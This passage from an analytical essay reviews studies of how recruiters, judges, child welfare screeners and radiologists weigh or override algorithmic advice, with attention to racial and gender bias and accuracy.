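The researchers have described this result in two ways. In one passage of the full report, they say that gender discrimination fell under both AIs because men were less disadvantaged than before. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter account of the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic AI produced discrimination against women. Both can be true if a small gap in favour of women became a smaller one in favour of men. In that case,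 an auditor who recorded only the size of the gap would miss the change in direction.

### Overrides that followed the reviewer's preferences

The more strongly professionals had said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose candidates from that group, regardless of the AI's grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when its advice matched those preferences.

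A professional who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that prefers men, even without looking at its grades. Such agreement therefore doesn't establish selective adherence, which would require professionals to give the advice more weight when they welcomed it. The researchers found that stated preferences influenced choices about as much with either AI as with none. This fits a simpler account, in which professionals gave the advice the same weight whether or not they welcomed it. That account also fits a final bias between the model's and the reviewer's.

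Accurate advice could make discrimination more precise, even if the AI is unbiased. Gaudeul and colleagues take this argument from a 2023 paper by T. A. Khan. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a prejudiced employer will hire a woman only if she is better by at least 2. With an AI that measures quality exactly, the employer always hires the man. Without it, the employer has to guess and will sometimes overestimate the woman's lead and hire her. In the experiment, neither AI made people's preferences count for more, which counts against the argument. But professionals who ignored most of the advice had little chance to use it in this way, so the argument may still apply where reviewers trust the model.

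### The two benchmarks

The Washington participants mostly passed on the model's bias, reproducing moderate bias almost exactly and reducing severe bias slightly. When the same people decided alone, they showed no racial gap. In high-status jobs, severely biased advice moved the share of their choices favouring White candidates by about 40 points, up or down depending on which group the model favoured. An employer that replaced unaided screeners like these with a biased model and a human check would therefore have introduced a racial gap.

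The professionals in Italy and Germany strongly dampened the generic AI's bias, removing most of its preference for men, but women still did worse than when the professionals had no AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but it leaves out how much of the bias the professionals kept out of their decisions. In doing so, they also lost the benefit of the AI's useful advice, which they ignored as often as its biased advice.

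### A third experiment, with explanations

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports a smaller hiring experiment whose result falls between the other two. In each of three rounds, 294 participants made 20 choices between two candidates, with AI recommendations only in the second round. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Whenever a man competed with a woman, some participants always saw the supposed AI recommend the man, while others always saw it recommend the woman.

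Participants followed the recommendations about 70% of the time when the candidates were comparable, which implies a weight of around 0.4. Only eight of the 294 participants mentioned noticing systematic bias, although a simple rule produced every recommendation in the mixed pairs.

Half the groups also saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome. A typical explanation was that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher. These explanations were false, because the program had chosen by gender and then looked for a score on which the other candidate was weaker. The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how much they trusted it.

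In the third round, without the AI, the explanations did seem to matter. People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen them shifted towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because people half-noticed the bias. But they had predicted a shift towards the AI's preference and did not test for resistance directly. The analysis also covers only the 130 participants who had seen pairs with equal total scores both before and after the AI. A reviewer who overcorrects is still biased, and the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on explanations to counter bias.

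### Why the weights differ

Implied weights of about 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 are far apart for three experiments on choosing people, and the designs differ in many ways.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Kuhl and Bush | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied weight | about 0.8 (severe bias) | about 0.4 | about 0.1 |
| Participants | online volunteers | online volunteers | HR and banking professionals |
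| Pay | flat | flat | partly by results |
| Time limit | four minutes per scenario | none reported | none reported per choice |
| Candidates | matched in quality | similar on average | visibly different |
| Told of the bias | no | no | yes |
| Stated preferences first | no | no | yes |

The warning about bias is the easiest explanation to check, because the Joint Research Centre's experiment compared a generic AI with a fair one. If the warning had put people off the generic AI, they should have followed the fair one more. They didn't, and they rated the two as about equally fair. So the warning can't by itself explain the low weight people gave the AI's advice. Seeing an AI's preferences laid out in a table, as both groups did, may still have made people more critical of it.

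Pay should have had the opposite effect, because following the generic AI would have earned the human resources professionals about 20 more points, or roughly €0.84. Perhaps people paid by results try harder to judge for themselves. But the sums were small and nobody learned how well the AI's choices had done, so the professionals had little incentive or opportunity to discover that it chose better than they did.

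Time pressure probably explains only part of the gap. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made experts rely on the AI only slightly more. But that task was different, and the Washington participants had much more to read. Someone with four minutes to read five résumés may form hardly any opinion of their own to weigh against a recommendation.

Professional status doesn't convincingly explain the difference either. Those pathologists, like the general practitioners who estimated cancer risk, moved their estimates roughly halfway towards the model's, so professionals don't generally ignore models. In the Washington experiment, people with hiring experience followed the advice about as much as everyone else.

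The remaining differences between the experiments are in the candidates and the stated preferences. In the Washington experiment, the four qualified résumés were equally good by design, so a participant had no reason to prefer one pair and lost nothing by following the advice. Kuhl and Bush's candidates were equal on average, but in a given pair the AI's choice could have clearly lower scores. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw applicants who differed in age, education and income, just after writing down what they thought of such differences. People therefore gave the advice less weight when they had more reasons of their own, as Yaniv's account of discounting predicts. This seems the most likely explanation of the three results.

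Neither experiment can show how much its time limit, pay scheme or way of choosing candidates affected the result, because each kept these constant. The Joint Research Centre also asked all participants for their preferences first, including those without AI, so its experiment can't show what effect this step had. A study that gave the same résumés to professionals and volunteers, and varied one of these conditions at a time, could separate their effects. Until then, employers should be cautious about applying either headline figure to their own recruiters. Real shortlisting may most resemble the Washington task at the margin, where several applicants are about equally good and a recommendation can decide who is chosen.

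### Recruiters and managers at work

Human review also reduced a model's bias in a study of working recruiters, but in a different way. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a model listed 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list and only search. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from the recruiters.

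Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected from the available CVs by the rate for men, so that 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.699 for the model's top recommendations, 0.813 for candidates recruiters contacted without checking the model's list, and 0.854 for those they contacted after checking it. When recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.791 for candidates they took from it and 0.876 for those they found by searching afterwards. So recruiters picked a group from the list that was more balanced by gender than the model's top recommendations, and their searches balanced it further.

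Human review clearly reduced the model's imbalance. Kaya and Bogers also argue that people and AI together are fairer than people alone, but this is less certain. Recruiters chose when to check the model's list, partly according to how difficult the job seemed. The model's top recommendations scored 0.710 on the vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The recommendations for the checked vacancies were therefore already about 0.03 closer to balance before any review. The difference between people alone (0.813) and people with AI (0.854) is only about 0.04, so most of the apparent benefit of combining the two could come from which vacancies recruiters chose to check.

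The measure also differs from the bias in the experiments, where the candidates were equally qualified or their performance was known. Men and women may look for different jobs, so equal selection rates from a whole database are not necessarily correct. But when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within each job category, men were over-represented in about 85% of categories, so the mix of jobs is unlikely to explain all of the imbalance.

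Recruiters changed the gender balance even though they couldn't see gender. They may have inferred it from the CVs and aimed for variety, as Kaya and Bogers suggest. A simpler possibility is that they searched by different criteria from the model's. The model may have learned old preferences from the years when recruiters still saw names and photographs, and recruiters running their own searches wouldn't necessarily share them. The Washington participants could only accept or reject the candidates they were shown.

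More freedom for the reviewer doesn't always improve the result. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still overrule the test, and among those with similar pools of applicants, the ones who did so more often hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they had useful information it didn't capture, their hires should have stayed at least as long. The study measured how long workers stayed, not whether the overrides favoured one group, so it can't show whether these managers made hiring less fair as well as less accurate.

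## Judges who may override a risk score

Bail decisions provide more evidence than hiring decisions about whether overrides are fair, because courts record the model's advice, the judge's decision and the defendant's race.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. According to Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), these hearings last two to five minutes, and the judge can detain the defendant, release them with conditions such as a cash bond, or release them without restrictions.

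A pretrial risk score predicts whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky used a checklist of 12 yes/no questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a misdemeanour record and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each, so a defendant with only these three scored 11. Judges heard only whether the total counted as low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24).

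Someone has to decide how much risk justifies bail before a score can become a recommendation. Kentucky's legislature did this in June 2011, when it told judges to set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from this default if they gave a reason. The legislature made no recommendation for defendants at high risk.

### What Kentucky's judges did with the recommendation

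Just before the law, 90% of cases had a low or moderate risk score, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of them. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law. The recommendation raised the share without money bail by about 15 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly half.

Much of this effect soon disappeared. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By early 2016, more than half of that gain was gone. Kentucky had switched to a different score in 2013, which may explain part of the decline, but Stevenson attributed it to judges returning to their old habits. Judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. Stevenson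 and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

Judges could already see the risk levels, but the recommendation still had an effect. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets judges share the blame for a mistake with the legislature. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside. This explanation fits the results for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Their low-risk label gave judges no new information, yet the share without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 points. But the same result could appear if judges disliked having to write down a reason for setting bail.

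Before the law required judges to look at the risk levels, some may have ignored them. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

Albright also cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which bears more directly on whether reviewers pass on errors. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and judges gave longer or shorter sentences as a result. So even a judge can pass on at least part of an error in the advice.

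### Equal scores, unequal leniency

Defendants with the same risk score received the same recommendation, but Albright (2024) found that it raised the share without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

These figures give a rough weight of advice. In the months before the law, judges set no money bail for about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. Following every lenient recommendation would have raised the rate to 100% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges raised it by 17.5 of a possible 69 points for white defendants, a weight of about 0.25, and by 9.4 of a possible 70 points for Black defendants, a weight of about 0.13. With the same score, a white defendant would then have had about a 49% chance of avoiding money bail and a Black defendant about a 39% chance. This matches the 10-point gap that Albright observed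 after the law among low- and moderate-risk defendants, where the two groups had fared about equally before.

The overall gap, across all risk levels, allows a comparison with both benchmarks.

| Decisions | White lead in avoiding money bail, in points |
|---|---|
| Judges before the recommendation | 1.4 |
| The recommendation, if always followed | 3.3 |
| Judges with the recommendation | 9.3 |

The recommendation alone would have produced a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 against 5.3). That gap is not necessarily bias, since the defendants' records differed. But the gap in the judges' decisions was much larger than both the recommendation's gap and the gap in their own earlier decisions. The earlier figure comes from less than three months of data and doesn't adjust for differences between cases. Even so, a reviewer who gives the advice a constant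 weight can't produce a gap larger than both.

The weight given to the score varied more between judges than between defendants before the same judge. Suppose the judges in two counties each set no money bail for 30% of defendants, whatever their race. After the law, one judge raises this to 50% and the other to 35%. If 90% of the white defendants and half of the Black defendants appear before the first judge, the rates become 48.5% for white defendants and 42.5% for Black defendants. Neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently, so checking each judge separately would not reveal this 6-point gap.

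In Kentucky, a judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points smaller for each additional 10 points in the judge's share of Black defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that a recommendation protects them less from political criticism in racially mixed places. But the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural, so other differences between rural and other counties may explain it.

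*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), an earlier analysis, gives more support to selective adherence by individual judges. Albright studied 383,080 bail decisions about men and found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants. Among defendants who came before the same judge in the same month, most of the new gap disappeared at low risk, but the gap at moderate risk remained. The two analyses covered different periods, and the earlier one left out women, so it is unclear how much individual judges contributed to the gap.

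Ben Green and Yiling Chen found more direct evidence of selective adherence in their 2019 online experiments. Participants followed a risk score more when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one. They were members of the public who read short profiles of real defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Some also saw a risk score and others judged the same profiles without it, so Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved predictions about each defendant. The participants were not judges and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail, so the experiments are better evidence that people can react this way than of how often judges do.

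### Outcomes nobody sees

Green and Chen knew whether each prediction was right because they used only defendants whom courts had released. Studies of judges' actual decisions must also include defendants who were detained. A court eventually learns whether releasing a defendant with a high score was a mistake, but it never learns whether detaining one with a low score was. The data therefore lack the outcomes needed to work out how the score would have performed on its own, since following it would have meant releasing some of the people the judges detained.

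Albright's studies avoid the problem by looking at judges' decisions instead of outcomes. They can show that judges were more lenient with some defendants than with others who had the same score, but not which overrides were wrong.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluates judges' overrides of an algorithm, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The data cannot show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Depending on whether all of them are assumed to behave well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

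To narrow this range, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random within each shift. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them than others. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everyone below that score. Repeating this for different scores shows how the algorithm would perform at any release rate.

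They then calculated, for each judge:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The release rates are matched because a judge may override the advice simply from a preference for releasing more people, or fewer. With equal rates, the comparison shows only who was better at choosing whom to release.

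The method builds on *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, in which Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used random assignment to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York City. They found that differences in risk could not account for about two-thirds of the gap in release rates.

### Most overrides made decisions worse

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The 69% estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Their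 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90% figure.

The comparison with random release implies, surprisingly, that the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those went on to miss court or be arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released. The 9% figure is fragile because so few defendants were detained. An error of one point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

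The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is more secure. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Results were similar when they counted only violent crimes or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second, so luck can't explain much of the difference between judges.

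Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which is evidence against the idea that the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for fairness. However, all the judges saw the scores, so the study can't show whether the scores made them more or less biased.

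### What a judge may know that the score leaves out

Defenders of judicial discretion reply that some overrides use information the score lacks. In one report from the city, for example, the algorithm recommended release with regular check-ins for a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial officer recommended a harsher decision, citing a threat to the victim or the public, evidence of mental illness, and the fact that the defendant was already on release for similar charges.

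Angelova and colleagues found that about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as the others did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The researchers then built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information the score already used. The better judges outperformed this second algorithm, which suggests that they were using relevant information that the score left out. The other judges did worse than it, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

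In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' financial resources, while the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. Experience, gender, race, political party and having been a prosecutor did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, although the standard error was 12 points.

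A court would therefore struggle to identify its better judges by their CVs or override rates. It would have to compare their decisions with later outcomes, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to make that comparison reliable.

When sentencing, judges may legitimately consider more than risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges in Virginia often gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores. A judge may reasonably think that a young person deserves less blame, even though these overrides look like errors when measured by reoffending alone. In the courts that used the scores most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, which is harder to defend.

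### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to compare a judge's decisions with and without the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that many US counties use. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the score before deciding whether to set cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment up front.

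Random assignment solves part of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose a judge sees the score for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another, and releases 700 from each. Of those released, 140 offend in the group without the score and 120 in the group with it. Nobody knows how many of the full 1,000 would offend if released, but the number should be about the same in both groups. So with the score, the judge must have imposed cash bail on 20 more people who would have offended and 20 fewer who would not. That is 20 fewer mistakes of each kind, however many of the 1,000 would have offended. The score never decided a case by itself, so the trial can give only a range of possible results for the score alone.

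In preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The score didn't substantially affect racial differences, but it seemed to widen an existing gender gap by making decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men at high risk. If that finding holds, the score induced a bias that an audit by race alone would miss.

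*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) then compared the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. Seeing the score's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The score alone generally did worse than the judge did with or without it, and it recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. Since the score had made little difference to the judge's racial gap, the judge seems to have kept most of this bias out of the final decisions. *Man and machine* likewise concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

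The Dane County result seems to contradict the finding that an algorithm beats nine judges in ten. This may be partly because the courts and scores were different, but the two studies also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County researchers tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, including the cut-off for cash bail. A score can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail far too often, and the 2020 analysis found that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe. If so, a judge who overrides many of them may be correcting for a badly set cut-off, and a court could make the same correction in every case by changing the cut-off itself.

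## Child welfare screeners who narrowed a model's racial gap

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, work with a risk score much like the ones bail judges see, but they know more about each case. When someone reports a concern about a child, a caseworker takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. After making this recommendation, the caseworker runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, and sees the score for the first time. A supervisor then reads the caseworker's report and the score together and makes the final decision.

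*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years, and another whether the county would place the child in foster care. Both used administrative records, such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public mental health services. The screen showed the family's highest score from either model, on a scale from 1 to 20. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could overrule this by recording a reason.

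State law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse, so the tool affects only reports of other problems, such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. These made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

### Wrong scores on the screen

For the tool's first year and a half, a software fault gave it wrong inputs for some families, often a zero where the county had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores. They compared the score shown with the correct score in 11,802 reports where workers had a choice. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

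When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these choices, as the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases that should have scored higher and in 15% of the other investigated cases.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, and clearly caught them only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory flag, compared with 57% of those flagged by mistake.

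Workers could produce this pattern without recognising that a score was wrong. Suppose two families both show a score of 12, but one should have scored 18 because it has a long record that the fault hid from the model. A worker who reads the records will worry more about that family, even if the worker gives every score the same weight. The comparison therefore shows that workers used a second source of information, but it is weaker evidence that they could tell correct scores from wrong ones.

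Workers investigated families whose correct score called for a mandatory flag about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Few scores were that far off, so this result may be imprecise. The displayed score probably did make some difference to workers, because the share of such families they investigated had risen from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived.

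This error was unusually easy for the workers to correct because they could still read the accurate records. But if neighbours and officials report Black families too readily, the records themselves will be skewed, and both the workers and the tool will rely on them.

### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues studied that second kind of error by comparing how often Black and white children faced an investigation. To calculate the rates for the tool alone, they assumed the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. After they published, the county sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in their *Extended Analysis*.

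| Decisions | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points | Gap as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |

Compared with the tool alone, the workers' decisions show strong dampening. Compared with the workers' own earlier decisions, the gap hardly changed.

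Other estimates of the reduction since the tool's introduction are larger than the figure of about 9% in the corrected data above. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports a 32% reduction in the gap in investigations, which was not statistically significant. It also cites an independent analysis of the county's data by Rittenhouse and colleagues that estimated a 46% reduction. These studies cover different periods and adjust for different factors, and all of them compare the years before and after the tool's introduction, when the county was also changing other policies.

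In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. The workers said the tool ignored the current allegation and gave high scores to families who had used many public services. One family with more than 50 uses of public mental health services scored 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes another worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the family's present situation. Five caseworkers said they considered whether racial bias had affected the report or the records.

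Black families in the county tend to have longer records, so discounting old records should narrow the gap. But the workers' accounts may be unreliable, because the researchers interviewed them three years after the period in the data and showed them the racial figures before asking for explanations. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, in which staff often cited a tool's reliance on old data and its lack of context to rationalise a decision that differed from the score. They paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. A worker's criticism of a score may therefore be accurate but not the reason for the override.

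### Loose adherence can narrow a gap by itself

A reviewer can shrink a model's gap without correcting anything. In the school example, the gap was multiplied by (u − a), the share of the model's flags that the reviewer upheld minus the share of other pupils the reviewer flagged. A screener who ignored the tool and tossed a coin for every family would make u and a equal, which would remove the gap.

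Calculations from the original paper's totals show that Allegheny County workers investigated about 69% of Black children and 65% of white children with scores of 15 or more. Among children with lower scores, they investigated about 45% and 40%. So workers investigated Black children slightly more often than white children with the same recommendation. If they had investigated both groups at the overall rates of 67% for higher scores and 42% for lower scores, the tool's 20-point gap would have shrunk to 5 points instead of 9.

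This doesn't prove that workers treated the two groups unequally, because Black children also had higher scores within each band. Of the Black children who scored 15 or above, 52% had a mandatory flag, compared with 44% of the white children. But the gap narrowed because workers departed from the tool so often with both groups, and the gap alone can't show whether those departures were wise.

The smaller gap also may not be fairer, because the share of children in danger may differ between the two groups.

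### Accuracy and a policy nobody proposed

In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and the workers were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures are 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

A coin toss would score 50% on this measure, which suggests that the measure is poor. It counts an investigation as correct if someone reported the child again within two months or the county removed the child from home within two years, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But only the county can remove a child, and it is more likely to do so after investigating. Workers also pointed out that separated parents sometimes report each other out of spite. They said they were looking for immediate dangers, such as a home without food,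 which the tool was never built to predict. There is therefore no good evidence on whether narrowing the gap reduced accuracy.

The comparison with the tool alone has another weakness. The county says it never uses the tool to replace staff, and Cheng and colleagues cite only critics who fear that it might. The researchers chose the cut-off of 15, partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. That is no longer true in the corrected data, where the cut-off would have led to investigations of 59% of the Black and white children, compared with the 47% the workers investigated. But the cut-off doesn't explain the whole difference. Investigating only the children with a mandatory flag, 27% of the total, would still have left a gap of 11.7 points.

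The workers' earlier decisions are the more useful benchmark for a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool. Comparing decisions before and after adoption is a weak way to measure the tool against that benchmark, and a randomised trial is much better.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers read out each allegation and decided together whether to investigate. For a random half of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care. The score drew mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the current allegation.

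Access to the score seems to have made children safer. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though the evidence for that result alone is weaker (p = 0.068). The teams did not investigate more families overall.

Seeing the score did not lead the teams to investigate more of the high-scoring children. The share they investigated hardly varied with the score, whether or not they could see it. By the usual measures, they gave the advice a weight of nearly zero, yet it changed which children they chose. Children whose reports they closed went on to have fewer harm-related hospital visits than those in the control group, so the teams had become better at recognising families who could be left alone. Their notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest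 that the teams could concentrate on the present because the score summarised the family's past. The averaging formula does not account for advice that changes what people pay attention to without moving their answer closer to the advice.

The racial results point in the same direction but are much less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than a low-scoring child who was not Black, while with the score the rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so a single child could change a rate by four percentage points. Gaps in hospital visits by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of the changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the trial paper had reported a significant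 result, and the county's 2024 summary lists it as significant, but Grimon and Mills have since traced it to a mistake they made in using their statistical software.

The researchers also estimated what the tool would have done alone, since the law ruled out testing this directly. If the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have chosen significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did. Workers with the score had smaller gaps than the tool alone for every group studied. For Black children, the gap was also smaller than when workers decided without the score. Giving the score the same weight in every case can't produce a gap smaller than both the tool's and the unaided workers'. Such a gap could have arisen if the teams became less concerned about Black children when scores were low but not more concerned when scores were high.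 Because the sample was small, this is only a possibility that needs testing.

### What made the overrides useful

The best-supported condition for good review is that reviewers have information independent of the model. Allegheny's workers could read the records behind a faulty score, and both counties' workers knew what the caller had alleged. The Washington résumé screeners had no such information. But extra information helps only if it is relevant and reviewers use it well, and most of the mid-Atlantic judges did not use theirs well.

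Discussion time may also matter. In Colorado, the benefits were concentrated in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Those cases were also harder, and no one varied the time available, so it's unclear from the trial whether the benefits came from the longer discussion or the difficulty of the cases.

Before the trial, the Colorado workers had trained on examples in which the score alone would mislead them, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. Allegheny's first users had instead spent years screening calls without a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the question of whether workers hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions before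 the tool existed. Following the scores more closely isn't necessarily worse, but it would pass on more of any bias in them.

Seeing the tool fail could also teach workers when to doubt it. One caseworker recalled investigating a family and finding nothing wrong, then seeing a high score when an anonymous caller repeated the complaint. But De-Arteaga and colleagues report no evidence that workers had noticed the software fault. None of these studies tested whether seeing the tool's mistakes helps people override it more accurately or just makes them ignore it.

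The county was still using the tool in 2026, according to Allegheny County DHS's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The second version, introduced in late 2018, predicts only foster care placement and can recommend closing a low-risk report as well as investigating a high-risk one. Families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, so they can't point out mistakes in them. That leaves the staff to catch mistakes, and after ten years with the tool, fewer of them can have learned to screen calls without it.

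## Clinicians shown wrong advice

A software fault gave child welfare workers some wrong scores, which is the only reason researchers could study how they handled them. In medicine, researchers usually create the wrong advice themselves, for cases where they already know the right answer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal or benign findings to probable cancer and guides what happens to the patient next. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that appeared to come from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

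| Readers | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Implied weight | Implied accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 | 49% |
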